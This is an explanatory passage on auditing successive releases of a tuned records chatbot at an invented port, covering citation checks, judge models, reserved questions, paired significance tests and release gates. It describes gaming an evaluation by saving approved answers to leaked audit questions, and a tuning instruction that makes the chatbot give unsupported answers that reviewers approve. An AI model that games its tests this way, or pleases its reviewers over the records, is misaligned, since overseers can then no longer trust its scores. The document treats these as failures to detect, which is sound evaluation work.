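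Newer general-purpose models haven't always cited cases more accurately than older ones. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked the citations. About 25 percent of citations were false for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name, so the full error rates were presumably higher.

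### Checking citations with software

Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models can find false citations. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from old appeal briefs and added 300 model-written summaries of court decisions. GPT-5 with search tools did best and caught 84.4 percent of the false citations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 55 percent, which implies that about 59 percent of its warnings were false alarms. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary documents, where errors are rarer.

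It caught 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 83.2 percent of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to find without a paid database. An archive can give its checking software the page numbers. None of the planted errors involved an overturned case, so the study doesn't show whether a model can detect outdated sources.

Software can also fail by accepting the closest source when none is right. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose, from a list of options, what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked one of the wrong options on 38 to 86 percent of these altered questions.

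Demir also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong option 30 percent of the time. But it answered "none of these" for 26 percent of the questions that had a right option, compared with less than 8 percent for every ordinary model. Accepting the best ordinary model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations, though people would have to review the disagreements.

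The port can run a similar test on its own judge model. It would give the judge a claim about Pier 4 and inspection reports on Pier 6 and other piers, but not the report that supports the claim, and count how often the judge accepts a wrong report as the source.

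## Auditing each new release of a tuned chatbot

An audit result applies to one release. After each new round of tuning by the port's developers, users get a different chatbot, and the previous release's scores are weak evidence about it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating tests whenever the prompts, the search or the model version changes. The port therefore needs an audit that it can run often and that another team could repeat from the saved files.

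### The procedure

| Step | Who does it | What the port keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the release and its records | A developer, with an archivist as witness | Model version or weights, instructions, settings, search index, transcriptions, page images |
| Draw 300 reserved questions | An outside auditor | The questions, how she drew them, and the facts each answer needs |
| Put each question to the old and new releases twice | The auditor, on copies of both systems | Every answer and the passages behind it |
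| Label the claims | Two outside checkers | Labels, reasons and disagreements |
| Run the withholding and altered-fact tests on 30 questions | The auditor | The altered records and the answers |
| Sort the round's comments into corrections and shaping | An archivist who has not commented on answers | The outcome of each comment |
| Report by question type and decide | The auditor reports, and the head of the archive decides | The report, the release rules and the decision |

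A small archive can combine some of these jobs, but the developers and the retired inspectors shouldn't choose the questions or label the claims.

Freezing means saving everything that can change an answer. A program can then compute a short code from the saved files, and computing it again will give a different code if anyone has altered them. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, a software library that computes such a code from the model, the data and the settings. Arora and colleagues warn that two runs with the same code can still give different results. The port should also freeze its scoring software. When Arora and colleagues changed only how their software extracted a model's answers from its text, the model's score rose from 58 to 91 percent.

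The auditor asks every question twice because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, put 400 questions to a chatbot twice with a small search index and twice with a larger one. A blinded judge model rated answers from different indexes as disagreeing 21.1 percent of the time and answers from the same index 10.9 percent of the time, so the larger index accounted for only about 10 points. Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points because gains and losses partly cancelled out. Comparing the exact wording would have been almost useless, since 75 percent of same-index pairs differed.

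At the port, the first answer counts towards the score and the second shows how much the chatbot normally varies. The auditor has to set this rule in advance, or she could score whichever answer looks better.

She then shuffles the 600 first answers and removes anything that identifies the release. As in chart re-abstraction, a second reader has already listed the facts each answer needs without seeing what the chatbot wrote. An answer counts as fully supported only if the records support every claim in it and it contains every fact on the list. If the records don't contain the answer, the chatbot has to decline. The checkers mark both releases' answers against the same records, and nobody opens the key that links answers to releases until the labels are final.

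The report needs separate results for each type of question because an overall figure can hide damage. In González and Díaz's test of four collections, the median score for agreement with the retrieved passages was a perfect 1.00 for each one. But the false copies lowered scores, mainly on questions about the altered facts, and the badly damaged documents lowered scores on questions that combined several facts.

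### Why reserved questions wear out

Reserved questions are audit questions that neither the developers nor the experts who give feedback have seen. If the auditor tells the developers that the chatbot got "Why did Pier 7 close?" wrong, they can save an approved answer to that question. The next audit will then show an improvement even if the answers about every other pier are as bad as before.

Using the same questions to choose between versions can also inflate the chatbot's score, even if no one reads the questions. Suppose the developers write 20 versions of the instructions and keep the one that scores best on the 300 questions. If the versions are equally good and any two of them get different results on 11 percent of the questions, the best score will typically be about 2.5 percentage points above the average by luck alone.

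In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can become. They created 20,000 artificial cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels chosen at random, so no program could predict the labels of new cases more than 50 percent of the time. They set half the cases aside for testing and searched the other half for numbers that seemed to predict the label. They kept only those that also seemed to predict it in the test half, and built a program from 500 of them. The program scored over 63 percent on the test half because they had used the same cases to choose the numbers and to grade the program.

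One remedy is to limit what the developers learn from each audit. Suppose everything they have learned so far amounts to *k* yes-or-no answers. They can then have received at most 2ᵏ different sets of results. If a release designed without any of those results has a chance β of getting a misleading score, the chance for a release designed after seeing them is at most

2ᵏ × β

After five audits that reported only "pass" or "fail", this limit is 32 times β. It is a worst case, and the real chance may be much lower. But a report that lists which of the 300 questions failed reveals 300 yes-or-no answers, which is too many for the formula to give a useful limit. The auditor should therefore give the developers the decision and a rough result for each question type, but not the questions.

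Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a method that adds random noise to some of the results it releases. Writing new questions is simpler, and such methods need a lot of data, while 300 questions is a small set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that another safeguard, the Ladder, could fail badly with small samples.

Reusing a test doesn't always do much harm in practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new tests for two well-known image collections and found that the ranking of the programs hardly changed, although *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that their scores generally fell. But *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its program semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team led the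 public ranking but came eighth on data that the organisers had kept hidden.

A records chatbot's test questions are probably easier to compromise than an image collection, because a developer who reads 20 failed questions can write approved answers to them in an afternoon.

The port could replace 100 of its 300 questions before each audit, so each question would be used in three audits. The auditor would also put the new questions to the old release, so that both releases answer the same 300. Retired questions would go to the developers for practice.

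The auditor can also use the 200 questions that carry over to check whether old questions have leaked or influenced the tuning. If the new release gains eight points on those and nothing on the 100 new ones, this has probably happened. A smaller gap could easily be chance. The auditor should also search the instructions, stored answers and training examples for close copies of reserved questions.

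### Checks that need no judge model

Some checks are simple enough for an ordinary program to run, which gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to rerun. AuditKIT has seven such checks for chatbots that search documents. The examples below are from the invented port.

| What the program checks | What a person has to supply | A failure at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Currency: the documents were in force on the relevant date | That date, and when each record lost force | The 1991 load limit, for a question about 1995 |
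| Access rights: the user may see the documents | Who may see what | A member of the public gets a closed medical file |
| Citations: the cited text exists and supports the answer | The right citations | A citation to a page that isn't in the report |
| Numbers: the figures are correct | The right figures | A depth of nine metres instead of six |
| Abstention: the chatbot declines when it should, and only then | Whether the records contain an answer | A closing date for a pier that never existed |
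| Evidence found: the search returned enough records | Sets of records that are sufficient | Only one of the two notes on Pier 2 |
| Evidence kept: those records reached the model | The same sets | The program trimmed the 1993 note from the prompt |

If a check lacks the information it needs, AuditKIT reports "unknown" and leaves the result out of the average. Otherwise, a chatbot with a missing log would look as if it had retrieved nothing. The auditor should publish the number of unknowns, since a good average over 40 questions is weak evidence about the 260 marked unknown.

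The checks depend on careful preparation. For example, a question about how the load limit changed needs both the old note and the new one. Differences in number format can also make a check fail. Arora and colleagues wrote a separate number check for a case study on company accounts, and it failed when one text had "$26.97 billion" and the other "26,974 million".

The case studies report no results for these seven checks, so nobody outside the project knows how many errors they catch. They probably work best on dates, numbers and missing records. A program that compares citations with a prepared list could pass an answer containing "mainly budget cuts", because the 1987 inspection report is the right record to cite for Pier 4.

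### Three hundred questions

Suppose the port runs this audit on the release that first contained the instruction about budget cuts. In the same tuning round, the developers also corrected transcriptions, changed the search settings and saved some approved answers. The inspectors review answers to 200 practice questions after every round, and the share they approve has risen from 78 to 88 percent.

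On the reserved questions, the number of fully supported answers has fallen from 240 to 225.

| Type of question | Questions | Old release | New release | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and names | 100 | 88 | 90 | 2 | 4 |
| Load limits and depths | 60 | 50 | 49 | 3 | 2 |
| Closures and repairs | 90 | 68 | 51 | 18 | 1 |
| Questions the records can't answer | 50 | 34 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
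| All | 300 | 240 | 225 | 24 | 9 |

A drop of 15 answers could be bad luck. McNemar's test, which a statistician published in 1947, estimates how likely that is by looking only at the questions where the two releases got different results. Here 216 answers were fully supported in both releases and 51 in neither, and those 267 can't show which release is better. If the releases were equally good, each of the other 33 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test calculates

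χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 9)² / (24 + 9) ≈ 6.8

If the releases were equally good, a value this high would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, prefer to calculate the chance directly and to count only results that make the new version look worse. The chance of 24 or more losses in 33 fair coin tosses is about 0.7 percent. The direct calculation is also better when few answers change, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it for fewer than 25 changes.

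Comparing the releases question by question makes a real difference between them much easier to detect. If the port had put 300 questions to the old release and a different 300 to the new one, scores of 80 and 75 percent would have been inconclusive. Two equally good releases would differ by five points or more about 14 percent of the time, because one set of questions might be harder.

Some of the 33 changes are probably ordinary variation. Kübler and colleagues point out that results often change between runs of the same model. But random changes should produce about as many gains as losses, so they don't easily explain a split of 24 to nine. The test assumes that the questions are independent. If several depend on the same record, the auditor should also resample them as a group.

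A port that looked only at the inspectors' approval would have released this version. The inspectors believe budget cuts closed the piers, so they approve when the chatbot gives that explanation. Some of the increase in approval may also reflect real improvements, such as the corrected transcriptions.

Approval and support are measured on different questions here, because the inspectors can't see the reserved ones. When the port retires 100 questions, it can measure both on the same questions by asking the inspectors to grade the new release's answers to them. If those 100 included eight of the 24 lost answers and the inspectors approved seven of those eight, that would be direct evidence that they approve answers the records no longer support.

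### Restoring one change at a time

Nearly all the damage is in answers about closures and repairs, which suggests but doesn't prove that the new instruction caused it. To find out, the auditor makes copies of the new release, restores the earlier version of one part in each, and asks each copy the 33 questions again.

| Version | Lost answers recovered, out of 24 | Gained answers kept, out of 9 |
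|---|---|---|
| New release, unchanged | 3 | 8 |
| With the old transcriptions | 3 | 4 |
| With the old search settings | 5 | 7 |
| Without the closure instruction | 18 | 8 |
| Without the new approved answers | 4 | 8 |

The first row is necessary because the auditor chose these questions for their unusual results, and some will return to normal by chance. Three lost answers come back when she asks again. Removing the closure instruction recovers 18, so the instruction caused most of the losses. The two extra answers with the old search settings could easily be chance. Results are worse with the old transcriptions, which suggests the corrections are worth keeping.

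Testing one change at a time can miss a fault with two sources. If the developers had also saved "mainly budget cuts" as an approved answer, removing only the instruction or only the answer might have no effect because the other would remain. When no single change explains the loss, the auditor can undo two at once, or start from the old release and add the changes one by one. With a fine-tuned model, she can restore the earlier weights only as a whole, so this test can't isolate the effect of one inspector's comments.

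The auditor tells the developers which change caused the damage but not which questions exposed it. The repaired chatbot is a new release and needs its own audit. She chose the repair because it worked on the existing questions, so she should add new ones about closures.

### Deciding whether to release

The port should set its release rules before anyone sees the results. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes software that a consulting firm uses for such decisions. The software gives one of four results: release, human review, block or not evaluable. Missing evidence can never lead to a release, and a critical failure blocks one whatever the average score. At the port, a new error about a load limit could be critical, because somebody might drive too heavy a lorry onto the pier.

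To compare two releases, the software estimates the probability that the new one is worse by more than a chosen margin (3 percentage points by default). It blocks the new release if this probability is at least 80 percent and flags it for human review if the probability is at least 50 percent but below 80.

Zeloni and colleagues treat the two sets of results as independent even when both come from the same questions. This gives a probability of about 72 percent for the port, so a person would review the release. Accounting for the pairing raises it to about 85 percent, which would block the release. They consider their method cautious, which is true when the observed drop is smaller than the margin. When the drop is larger, as it is here, the extra uncertainty makes a block less likely.

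In their simulations, the stricter version of the software, using 200 questions, still approved 22 percent of the new releases that were truly 5 points worse than the old ones. It also held back 24 percent of those that were neither better nor worse. A paired test on more questions does better. If 11 percent of results change, as they did at the port, Kübler and colleagues' formula gives a 300-question test about an 83 percent chance of detecting a 5-point drop, compared with about 45 percent for a 100-question test.

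Even a test with 300 questions would miss a 2-point drop about three times in four. Five releases in a row could each lose 2 points and still pass a comparison with the release before. The port should therefore also compare every release with a fixed earlier one, such as the first.

A paired test doesn't show whether either release is good enough. The port's old release fails on a fifth of the reserved questions, and users will keep getting its answers if the port blocks the new one. The best choice is probably to remove the closure instruction, keep the corrected transcriptions and audit the result. The port also needs a minimum score for each question type, and should stop the chatbot from answering any type for which neither release reaches that score.

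There is little evidence that release checks work in practice. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, one such check held back a version with inadequate citations. The developers never had to withdraw a version that had passed, but an unsupported answer may go unnoticed for much longer than four weeks.

An institution can test its audit by damaging a release on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed important safety rules from a system's instructions, and the share of answers that met the policy fell by more than 90 points. The release check caught this change and a subtler one that lowered the share by 8 points in one test and 2 in another. The port could add one false instruction to a sound release and see whether its auditor notices.

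### What it costs

If each answer has eight claims, 600 answers contain 4,800 claims. At a minute and a half per claim, one person needs 120 hours to label them, and having a second person label them all too doubles the total. If both releases give the same answer with the same citations, the checkers need to label it only once.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They removed almost half of one large test this way and kept most of the questions whose results did change. The port would then need fewer questions to find out whether a release has become worse. But the remaining questions no longer represent what users ask, so the port would need a separate random sample to estimate the chatbot's overall error rate.

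A judge model can do some of the labelling, but well-formatted output doesn't show that its scores are accurate. Zeloni and colleagues tested a cheap judge model that always returned its scores in the correct format, with plausible explanations. When they gave it one supported and one unsupported answer, it scored the supported one higher only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A stronger model did so 78 percent of the time overall but only 62 percent on legal contracts. Both models are now old, but a newer one could also do well on one kind of document and badly on another. Zeloni and colleagues call for at least 100 examples labelled by two people before a judge model's scores can influence a release.

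The port doesn't need a full audit for every comment. After correcting a single transcription, the developers can run the automated checks and their practice questions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping 50 to 200 test cases to run after every change. Changes to the instructions, search settings or model weights can affect any answer, so they need the full audit. Collecting comments for three months and addressing them in one release would limit the port to four full audits a year.

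### Between audits and when the supplier changes the model

Between audits, the port can run the access check on live answers and confirm that every cited page exists. Most of AuditKIT's other checks need a prepared answer or list of records, which live questions don't have. The port could also ask 40 fixed questions every week, separate from the reserved ones, and track how often the chatbot declines to answer. With only 40 questions, the port will notice a broken search index but not a gradual deterioration.

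The chatbot can also change without any action by its developers, because many institutions rent their language model from a supplier, who may replace the model or compress it to run more cheaply. Even the same model can answer differently on different hardware, or when the supplier processes a question together with others. Kübler and colleagues note that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. A few different answers in the weekly check therefore don't prove that the supplier has changed anything. The port should ask those questions several more times and run a full audit if the new answers persist.

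The port's contract should name a fixed model version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. The port should treat a replacement model as a new release even if the records and instructions are the same. If the judge model changes too, the auditor should first have it relabel old answers that people have already checked. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether a change in score comes from the chatbot or the judge.

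The port rents the model and can't save its weights, so nobody can put new questions to the old release after the supplier switches it off. Before then, the auditor should write the reserved questions for the next few audits, run them on the old release and seal the answers.
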